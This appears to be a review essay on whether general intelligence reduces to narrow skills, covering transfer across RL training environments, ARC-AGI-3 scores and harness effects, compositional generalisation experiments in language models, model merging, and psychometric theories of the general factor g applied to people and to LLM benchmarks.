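Those who favour breadth expect training on a wider range of environments to produce a better learner. *RLVE* (2025) tests this by training four models on larger and smaller collections of environments, then evaluating them on 50 environments left out of every collection. All four models did better when trained on larger collections. The paper argues that more data alone would not have produced this improvement, because even one environment can generate unlimited problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation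 with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. A Llama model trained on the artificial set did better on mathematics, which neither set contained, despite having less data.

Training in a single environment seems to transfer much less. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training two models in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, raised their scores there by 79 and 65 points. Single-environment training raised scores in environments the models had not trained in by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

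Transfer depends heavily on how much the new environment differs from the training environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes agents that learned to search for information in a fictional world. They did about as well in new fictional worlds that shared no facts with their training, including one ten times larger, so they had learned how to search rather than memorized answers. But the way of searching and the kinds of question were the same. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from adding worlds with different rules, and argues that language agents often fail when the rules change.

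The evidence that broad training helps is good but limited. The environments that *RLVE* held out of training still resembled the training environments, because in both a program generated the problems and checked the answers. Patel is concerned with work where nobody has written a scoring program and the worker learns from a colleague's remark. Broad training might help there too, but these experiments don't test that.

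### Success on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning in new environments. It consists of games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers can run, and 55 reserved for a competition. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person playing for the first time. A system that uses twice as many actions as the person on a level gets about a quarter of the credit for it.

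People can solve every game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI systems scored less than 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed the record when it became too long. It produced the higher score and cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,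 not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

Better memory also improved Sol's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long records tripled its score. The model's weights were the same, so the lower score partly reflected the test conditions. The Standard harness makes it easier to compare companies, while the one with these settings may be closer to how people use the models.

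Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. The games used for the official score are not public. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, which it wrote in a shorthand it had invented. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result a step change in solving new environments on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. But ARC Prize has not called the model an AGI, and one of its founders said that the evidence for that was lacking.

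How much transfer was involved depends on Astra's training data, which OpenAI has not published. A developer who had studied the 25 public games could build thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The hidden games would still be new, but the model would have had a lot of practice at working out the rules of grid games. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, and it could not be detected from the score, which is based only on the actions a system takes during a game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the experience a system had beforehand.

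Preparing for the contest can bring some success even with little computing power. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system built for the contest that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The conditions were too different for a direct comparison with Astra, but the system's designers knew in advance that it would face grid games, although the system itself was not given this information.

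Changing the games would help separate practice from transfer. The organisers could replace the grids with sounds, text or simulated machinery and still require models to discover the rules. If a model then lost most of its advantage, it had probably learned about grid games in particular. OpenAI could run a more direct test by training two otherwise identical models, one with game-like environments and one without, and publishing both scores.

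## Can a model combine skills that it learned separately?

Weak transfer between tasks would matter less if a system could combine the narrow skills it already has. Suppose one model can double a number, another can add three, and someone asks the system to add three to 5 and double the result. The switched system would return 10 or 8 instead of 16, because it sends the request to only one of the two models. Some part of the system has to call the adding model first and then pass its result to the doubling model. A list of the two separate skills does not include this combination. The order also matters, because doubling first would give 13.

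Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve a task that combines known skills in a way not seen in training. It is the most direct test of whether general intelligence reduces to narrow tasks. If a model that learned f and g separately can then do f(g(x)), a collection of narrow skills can account for much of general intelligence. Otherwise, something besides the skills is needed to combine them.

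There are too many combinations of skills for a system to learn each one as a separate task. Choosing 5 skills from 100 gives 75,287,520 combinations, or 9,034,502,400 if their order matters. Ten examples of each ordered combination would total more than 90 billion. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues from a similar count that a general system must learn basic skills from simple tasks and then learn how to combine them.

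### Early failures and later successes

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "walk left and run twice", each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. Anyone who understood "walk twice" and "jump" could carry out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

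The two researchers largely solved this problem in 2023, without a special architecture. They trained a network on a long series of small invented languages. Words had new meanings in each language, so the network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then combine them. It then made errors on fewer than 1% of SCAN's tests with recombined words, but it still failed when a command required a longer output than any in training.

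Nouha Dziri and colleagues found similar limits in large language models in 2023. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. After they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised but got almost none of the larger ones right. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen, rather than applying a general procedure.

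Later models have overcome several of these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model to break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve those first. Given 14 worked examples, the model got more than 99% right, even on the long commands. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to about nine digits with reasonable accuracy, and a model that can run a program can multiply numbers of any practical size. In each case the system writes down intermediate results or passes them to a program, so each step resembles a problem it has already learned to solve.

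Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed in 2023 that the ability to combine skills could emerge from scale alone. In their theory, each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and a larger model makes errors on fewer pieces. Because the skills are mixed at random, the improvement has to extend to combinations of skills as well as single ones. By their estimate, a model ten times larger can combine about twice as many skills with the same competence.

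In the Skill-Mix test, from a group that included both of them, a model has to write a few sentences on a given topic that show several skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, picked at random from a list of about 100. GPT-4 sometimes succeeded with five skills. With 100 topics, there are more than seven billion combinations of five skills and a topic, so GPT-4 can't have seen most of them before. But a metaphor and a red herring can appear in the same paragraph without either depending on the other, whereas f can't be computed without the output of g.

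### Practising pairs of functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of combination. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does from worked solutions, and after that it saw only the names. The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways on half of the functions and tested each copy on combinations of the other half.

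| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | almost 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained with RL on single functions got about 90% of them right. If applying two functions only required applying each one correctly, and errors were independent, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs. It solved less than a third of that. RL on pairs also improved accuracy on longer chains, from 1% to 15% for chains of four functions.

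Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors on chains of three functions. In more than half of its answers, the model trained on single functions did not combine the functions at all, for example applying only one of them. After RL on pairs of functions, these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

This is good evidence that the model had the separate skills but did not combine them, and weaker evidence that RL created the ability to combine them. The first stage of training used more than 100,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught the model to look for only one. RL on pairs could then have partly removed that habit. If so, allowing more attempts should have narrowed the gap between the models, but on chains of five functions the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt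 to about 25 with roughly a thousand.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with a smaller Qwen model and arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers. In their composed problems, the answer to one part is used in the next. RL made the model much better at problems of three to five parts if it had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning, but did not help at all if it had seen only the separate kinds of problem. They say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

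How often the models succeeded early in training may explain the difference. RL can't reinforce correct answers that a model never gives. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 57% of problems, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so on fewer than 1%. Yuan and colleagues started RL with pairs, which their model could probably solve occasionally, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three parts.

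*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Models trained directly with RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Models that first imitated composed examples reached about 40%, and RL with half the training budget then raised this to about 50%. When none of the functions changed the string's length, these two figures were 48% and 61%. So some of the difficulty of longer chains may come from unwieldy strings rather than from combining the functions.

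Training on pairs also helps with more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that solving the second requires a value from the first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on chains of three problems, with and without pairs in the RL training.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
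| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Unlike with the string functions, the models could often solve these problems even without practice on pairs. Pretraining text contains a lot of reasoning in which one result feeds into another, so a language model rarely starts with isolated skills. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) examined the role of pretraining using an artificial grammar, where they controlled everything the model saw. RL combined basic rewriting steps into longer, reusable procedures, but this required pretraining that had organised the steps into procedures rather than only exposing the model to them.

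### Why a chain is harder than its links

Suppose we start with the list [1, 2, 3]. Inserting 4 at position 2, counting from zero, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. Deleting position 0 then gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Each step is easy, but a model that practised only single steps has never had to keep track of a list after changing it.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations like these with RL on sequences of them. Models trained on single operations got better at those but improved little on sequences, while models trained on sequences improved at both. The comparison was not quite even, because a composed problem gives more practice than a single operation. But more practice with single operations can't be the whole explanation. In the hardest setting,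 where separate branches of a calculation have to be merged, every model was almost perfect at the single operations, yet the performance of the model trained only on those fell to almost zero on the composed tasks as they grew.

They explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often composed tasks fail:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on the single-step training problems. Each kind of step has a ratio, the average number of times it occurs in a composed task divided by its share of the single-step training, and C is the largest of these ratios. If a task has ten steps and training covers each kind of step in proportion to how often it occurs, C is 10, so with an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of the tasks fail. But if one kind of step occurs once in every task and makes up only 1% of the training, C is at least 100, and the bound gives no guarantee at a 1% error rate.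 A model that fails only at that step has an error rate of 1% but fails every composed task.

Small errors add up over a long job, but combining skills also produces situations that practice with the separate skills rarely covers. Branches make this worse because the model has to choose which one to work on next. That choice never comes up in a single-step task, so even perfect scores on the separate steps don't show how the model will choose. It is easier to infer performance on the separate steps from performance on composed tasks. If an error in the first step always ruins the result, a model that solves 90% of composed tasks must get at least 90% of first steps right.

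The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted solutions by structure. A solution like (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, with the same number of steps on each side, while a × (b + (c − d)) nests one calculation inside another. With RL, the model generalised to structures it had not seen in training, but it learned the balanced ones first and continued to struggle with calculations nested on the right.

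### When the parts have to change

In all these experiments, a solver can combine the skills without altering them. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, ask for more. They wrote generators for 40 kinds of mathematics problem and used them to separate three kinds of generalisation:

- Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice with an eight-sided one.
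- Compositional generalisation solves a problem that needs two methods learned separately.
- Transformative generalisation requires giving up a familiar method that no longer works and finding a different one.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. The model often improved greatly on harder problems of the same kind. Accuracy on logic puzzles started at about 30% and rose by 61 points on puzzles of the practised difficulty and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. But the model found the greatest common divisor of large numbers only 3% of the time at the hardest level, even after training on all the easier levels.

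The compositional results were much weaker. In one setting, accuracy rose from 13% to about 80% on polygon-rotation problems and from 6% to 22% on pattern-matching problems. Accuracy on problems that combined two practised skills mostly rose by about 6 percentage points or less, although the best setting gained 15. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On one transformative problem type, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell by 30 points from 70% before RL, apparently because training strengthened a method that did not suit the new problems.

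Yuan and colleagues suggest that the compositional results were poor because nothing in the training rewarded combining skills. That is probably part of the reason, but some of OMEGA's problems also need more than the two skills. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2, so a solver who compares only real roots will wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. To find it, the solver has to see that division works for polynomials much as it does for whole numbers, which neither training task teaches.

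Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a solver could handle by applying the two skills in sequence. This makes their test more realistic but its failures harder to interpret, since a model may fail because it cannot combine its skills or because the problem needs an idea that was not among them. The model they trained was also small, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can combine.

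### Adding the weights of two models

Engineers can also try to combine skills without any further training. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. Let θ₀ be the weights of a pretrained model, and let θ_A and θ_B be the weights after fine-tuning copies of it on tasks A and B. The differences τ_A = θ_A − θ₀ and τ_B = θ_B − θ₀ are called task vectors, and the merged model has the weights

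θ = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

where λ is a scaling factor that the engineers choose by testing a few values. For pairs of image classification tasks, merged models kept about 99% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With eight tasks at once, the best model kept about 91%.

Let τ_A and τ_B be the changes in a model's weights from fine-tuning on task A and on task B. Adding both changes to the original model keeps both skills if τ_B barely changes the outputs on inputs from task A, and τ_A barely changes the outputs on inputs from task B. A model with two weights shows how this can fail. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1, so fine-tuning gives the weights (1, 0). If task B has the input (0, 1) and the correct output 1, its weights are (0, 1), and the sum (1, 1) solves both tasks. But if task B's input is (1, 1), fine-tuning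 gives (0.5, 0.5). The sum is then (1.5, 0.5), which outputs 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B. Training on both tasks together would give (1, 0), which solves both.

Merging also usually requires the models to start from the same pretrained weights, because two networks can store the same skill in different places. When these conditions hold, merging can work about as well as training on a mixture, as it did on average in *To Mix or To Merge*.

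A model can keep both skills without being able to use them together. Adding task vectors can't by itself specify an order, because τ_A + τ_B equals τ_B + τ_A. Suppose a model computes ax + b, with a = 1 and b = 0 at the start. Learning to double increases a by 1, and learning to add three increases b by 3. The merged model computes 2x + 3, which is correct for doubling and then adding three. It is wrong for the opposite order, and it can no longer do either task alone. A language model can avoid this because its output depends on the request, but the ability to follow the request has to come from something other than adding the vectors.

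Merged models have nevertheless solved tasks that need two skills at once. Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 on mathematics in English and another on general instructions in a language with little mathematical training data, such as Swahili or Bengali. They replaced the first and last layers of the mathematics model with those of the language model. The merged model was better at mathematics in that language than either specialist. In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist to solve word problems by writing code. Their method, which learned how much weight to give each specialist, did better than training on a mixture of the two kinds of data. In both cases the pretrained model could already connect language or code with reasoning to some extent, so merging may have improved the individual skills in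 a combination the model could already make.

### Does the ability to combine carry over?

If a model had to learn how to combine each new set of skills, the huge number of possible combinations would remain a problem. Yuan and colleagues therefore tested whether RL on pairs of string functions helps with Countdown. Without RL, a model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of the problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%, although none of the RL was on Countdown itself. With four numbers, the best score was only about 6%. A model with the same RL on string functions but no training in basic Countdown skills failed completely.

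This is surprisingly strong transfer between tasks with little in common, and it suggests that the model partly learned how to combine skills in general. It also shows that a model can't make up for a missing skill by combining the ones it has. He, Li and colleagues found much the same with models trained on composed tasks, which improved only modestly on problems that needed new skills, such as working in several dimensions.

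Skill-Mix provides similar evidence for writing. In 2024 Haoyu Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills, including ones that had not appeared in those texts.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. They distinguish skills from routing, which determines which earlier result a step uses. When they left a skill or a form of routing out of RL on string functions, practising it alone did not make up for the omission, but practising combinations that included it did. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' success on functions absent from RL. Both results can be true if a general ability to combine parts lets a model use a new one, but practising combinations that include the new part makes the model much more reliable at using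 it.

A program outside the network can also do the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that keeps a long text outside the model. The main model writes code that splits the text up and sends the pieces to fresh calls of a model. This is meant to give every call a kind of input the model can already handle, even if the whole task is new. They trained only the main model's decisions about how to divide the work, using short tasks, and tested the system on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. A model that had to read everything itself often did better on the short training tasks but much worse on the long ones.

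The same strategy worked on new subjects. A system that learned to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding mathematics problems with similar solutions. The two tasks require different judgements, but both involve comparing and ranking many items. The model already had the abilities needed to make these judgements, and training taught it a procedure for using them.

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, describe such a procedure as a mapping that takes tasks as inputs. Their network learned to turn the task of winning a card game into the task of losing it, using games where it had practised both. It could then play to lose at a game it had only tried to win. Across several domains, it often achieved 80–90% of the best possible performance on a new task without any data from that task.

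Unlike a function that doubles numbers, which takes a fixed kind of input, a procedure for combining tasks can take skills that the system learned after the procedure, as long as their inputs and outputs fit together. Even a small procedure can therefore make many separately learned skills useful in new ways. Engineers could build it as a separate part, which supports the construction claim, but like an integrator that can handle any report, it would not be narrow.

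## Do correlated test scores point to one general ability?

Psychologists could not count a person's mental skills directly, so they looked for general intelligence by comparing test scores. In an early and influential paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) studied 24 village schoolchildren, 23 boys at a preparatory school and 27 adults. He found that people who did better on one measure tended to do better on the others.

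A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if they show no tendency to do so, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Since Spearman's work, researchers have found positive correlations between almost all mental tests, in many different populations. They call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is the main evidence that people have something like a general ability.

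### From correlations to a general factor

Spearman explained the pattern with a single quantity, g, that affects every test. In his model, a person's score on test i is

z_i = a_i g + s_i

Here z_i is the score's distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are), and s_i is the part specific to that test, including luck. The loading a_i is how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, a_i × a_j. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would correlate as follows.

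| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B (0.8) | 0.72 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | | 0.42 |
| D (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |

A's correlations with C and D are in the ratio 7 to 6, and so are B's. Spearman found roughly this pattern in his own data and called it hierarchical order. He saw correctly that a general factor would produce it, but wrongly concluded that hierarchical order proves there is a general factor.

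A common method today is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person and calculates the share of the total variance that this sum accounts for. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, it is 55%, and each of the nine remaining components accounts for 5%. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence tests, and it predicts school results, job performance and health.

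When all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. Finding such a component therefore adds little information beyond the correlations. The important questions are how large the component is and what produced it.

### People compared with one another

The general factor describes how people differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, warn that it does not imply a general intelligence module in the brain. Someone could know exactly how people solve arithmetic problems without knowing why some people are better at it than others, or the reverse. If everyone had identical abilities, scores would not vary and there would be no general factor, although each mind would still work as it does now.

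*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper with the same first author, uses lakes as a comparison. If biologists measured the water quality, plants and fish of many small lakes and found that good lakes were better on every measure, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lakes. That factor could arise without any single substance that makes lakes good, because clear water helps plants and plants help fish.

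A factor can cause the measurements it is drawn from or only summarise them. If we take readings from a set of thermometers in many places, the factor behind them is temperature, which causes the readings. An index of a country's economy also summarises many measurements that rise and fall together, but it does not cause any of them. g could be more like temperature or more like the index, and at least three explanations fit the correlations between test scores.

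### One ability or many bonds

Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy. Others have since proposed the brain's processing speed, the capacity of working memory (which holds and manipulates information for a few seconds), brain size and the efficiency of neurons. There is good evidence that these matter for intelligence, but after a century of research, psychologists have not agreed that any of them is the source of g.

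Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that every test uses a random sample of them. For example, suppose there are 100 bonds whose strengths vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. Two tests that each use 50 bonds chosen at random will share about 25. If they share exactly 25, their covariance is 25 and each test's variance is 50, so they correlate at 25/50 = 0.5.

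If one test draws a fraction p of the bonds and another a fraction q, the expected overlap is 100pq, and the correlation is about

100pq / √(100p × 100q) = √p × √q

This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model. Tests that draw 81, 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 bonds would on average produce exactly the table above. Hierarchical order therefore can't prove that a general factor exists.

Thomson's theory is close to the ensemble view, except that his parts, which he called bonds, are much smaller than tasks, and each contributes to many tasks. His theory also attributes the positive manifold to how abilities are measured, since the correlations would vanish if psychologists could test one bond at a time.

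The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to explaining g by shared bonds. First, some very narrow tests depend strongly on g, although they should draw on few bonds. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while two similar tasks, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, whereas damage to shared bonds should impair many. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. They also note that nobody seems able to write a test that measures only one thing, so some overlap between tests is inevitable.

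### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child find better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The researchers borrowed an equation from the study of ecosystems:

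dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j ≠ i} M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, and a_i sets how fast it grows. K_i is the limit it would reach without help, which differs from person to person, and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at K_i. With help from other abilities, growth stops at a higher level:

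x_i = K_i + Σ_{j ≠ i} M_ij x_j

Suppose there are two abilities, and each adds half its level to the other (M = 0.5). A child with limits of 3 and 3 ends up at 6 and 6, since 6 = 3 + 0.5 × 6. A child with limits of 6 and 3 ends up at 10 and 8. Only one of the second child's limits is higher, but that child scores higher on both tests.

Solving the two equations gives x_1 = (4/3)K_1 + (2/3)K_2 and x_2 = (2/3)K_1 + (4/3)K_2. If the limits vary independently, each with a variance of 1, then each score has a variance of 16/9 + 4/9 = 20/9, and their covariance is 8/9 + 8/9 = 16/9. The scores therefore correlate at 16/20 = 0.8. A tester would find a strong general factor, even though the model contains no general ability and the correlation comes entirely from interactions between two separate abilities.

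Much weaker interactions are enough if there are more abilities. In the main simulation there were 16, each helping every other with M = 0.05, and they correlated at about 0.5. In this case, every ability works out as

x_i = (K_i + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The sum functions as g, but people can reach the same high total in different ways. One may have an exceptional memory, another a gift for language, and a third no particular weakness. If g were a single ability, people with equal g would have the same amount of that ability.

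The pattern still appears when some abilities hinder others, as long as most interactions are positive. When the researchers made interactions strong within four groups of abilities (0.08) and weak between them (0.02), four narrower factors appeared below the general one, which is closer to the results of real intelligence tests.

If all abilities interact equally strongly, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations between test scores as a single factor with equal loadings. In that case, testing more people or adding more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two theories. Researchers have to change one ability and measure the effect on the others.

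### What training one ability does to the rest

Experiments of this kind began around the time of Spearman's work. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise tasks such as marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, and tested them on similar tasks before and after. In the first paper of the series, based on six people, they concluded that improving one mental function need not improve similar ones and may even harm them, and that gains from practice carried over only where the two functions had identical elements.

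Psychologists now distinguish near transfer between closely related skills (algebra helping with geometry) from far transfer between only loosely related ones (algebra helping with Chinese). Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many experiments in which children learned music or chess or trained their working memory. The table shows the trained children's average advantage in standard deviations, first over children who did nothing special and then over children who did some other activity.

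| Training and test | Compared with nothing | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music, distant skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, distant skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The second comparison is fairer because any new activity can create excitement and raise expectations. With this comparison, far transfer almost disappears, while near transfer stays nearly the same. Only one chess study had made this comparison, and it found an advantage of 0.10.

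Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people in cognitive ability, and stronger players tend to score higher. According to Sala and Gobet, this is because people with more ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Expert players rely on their knowledge of tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which is of little use elsewhere. A correlation between two skills is therefore poor evidence that practising one improves the other.

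A larger review by the same pair, Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, covers nearly 22,000 participants and adds video games and games that involve physical exercise. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It was 0.00 when they counted only comparisons with another activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A group of 48 researchers had argued that each kind of training should be judged separately because the programmes differ so much. Gobet and Sala answer that the averages for ten combinations of training and age group ranged only from −0.03 to 0.02, a narrower range than would be expected by chance. However, the chess result rests on only three samples, and results in the music and action-game studies still varied slightly more than chance would explain.

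### Which explanation survives?

These results fit most easily with a g that practice can't change. Training would then improve only the specific part of a skill. But if g is fixed by biology, it is hard to explain the Flynn effect, the rapid rise in intelligence scores of roughly one standard deviation per generation. The gains were uneven across tests, though, so they may not be gains in g.

Thomson's theory fits the transfer evidence less well if practice strengthens bonds. If each test uses 50 of 100 bonds, strengthening every bond in one test equally would improve the other test by half as much. A gain of 0.44 in memory would bring a gain of 0.22 elsewhere, which is outside the range consistent with Sala and Gobet's data (−0.05 to 0.15). A defender of the theory would have to say that practice mostly strengthens bonds that few other tests use, as Thorndike and Woodworth's results suggest.

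Mutualism's prediction depends on the number of abilities. The table below shows predictions from models in which all abilities correlate at about 0.5, assuming that training raises one ability by 0.44 standard deviations and keeps it there until the others have adjusted.

| Number of abilities | Strength of each interaction (M) | Gain in each other ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
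| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.04 |

The two-ability example with M = 0.5 predicts a gain of 0.22, so the data are evidence against interactions that strong. But a gain of 0.07 or 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero in the 2017 analysis. The corrected estimates from 2022 are more precise, and their sampling error suggests a margin of roughly 0.03 on either side of zero for all the programmes together. This is some evidence against the 16-ability model, if the corrections are right and the other programmes improved the trained ability by a similar amount.

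Van der Maas and colleagues, who defend mutualism, make much the same point in their 2017 paper. They say it is important that the model needs only weak and sparse interactions, because transfer during development is often weak and limited to related abilities. The 2006 paper adds that an ability can correlate highly with g either because it influences many others or because many others influence it. If working memory is mainly influenced by other abilities, training it will do little for them. The length of the experiments may also matter, since they were fairly short and the model describes growth over a whole childhood. In the model, the abilities' final levels don't depend on their starting levels, so a temporary boost that left K unchanged would fade.

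These are reasonable answers, but they make the theory hard to refute. With enough abilities and weak enough links, mutualism can produce any correlation while predicting no measurable transfer from training a single ability. Its defenders need other evidence, such as studies that follow children for years to test whether those with better memories at one age gain more in reasoning later.

One such test is whether the general factor strengthens with age, as it should if abilities start out unrelated. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gilles Gignac examined its strength in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. It rose only slightly up to about the age of ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of tests. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he noted important limitations. Van der Maas and Kan replied that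 his main premise was wrong. In one of the 2006 simulations, with M = 0.065, the general factor did reach full strength before the average ability had grown much. That answers Gignac, but it also means that the predicted rise could be observed only during a very small part of childhood.

The lack of far transfer refutes the version of the compact view in which practice at one task improves the general method and so helps with many others. People could still have a general way of learning that stays the same while years of chess fill their memories with chess positions. The training studies are strong evidence against raising general ability by exercising one part of it, but much weaker evidence on whether a general ability exists.

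### A general factor in AI systems

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. David Ilić and Gignac did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people. They suggested that the tests may have been too similar. They preferred to call the factor artificial general achievement rather than artificial general intelligence, which they thought should also cover spatial tasks.

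Later studies also found that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), where the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, though only 19 models had scores on all five.

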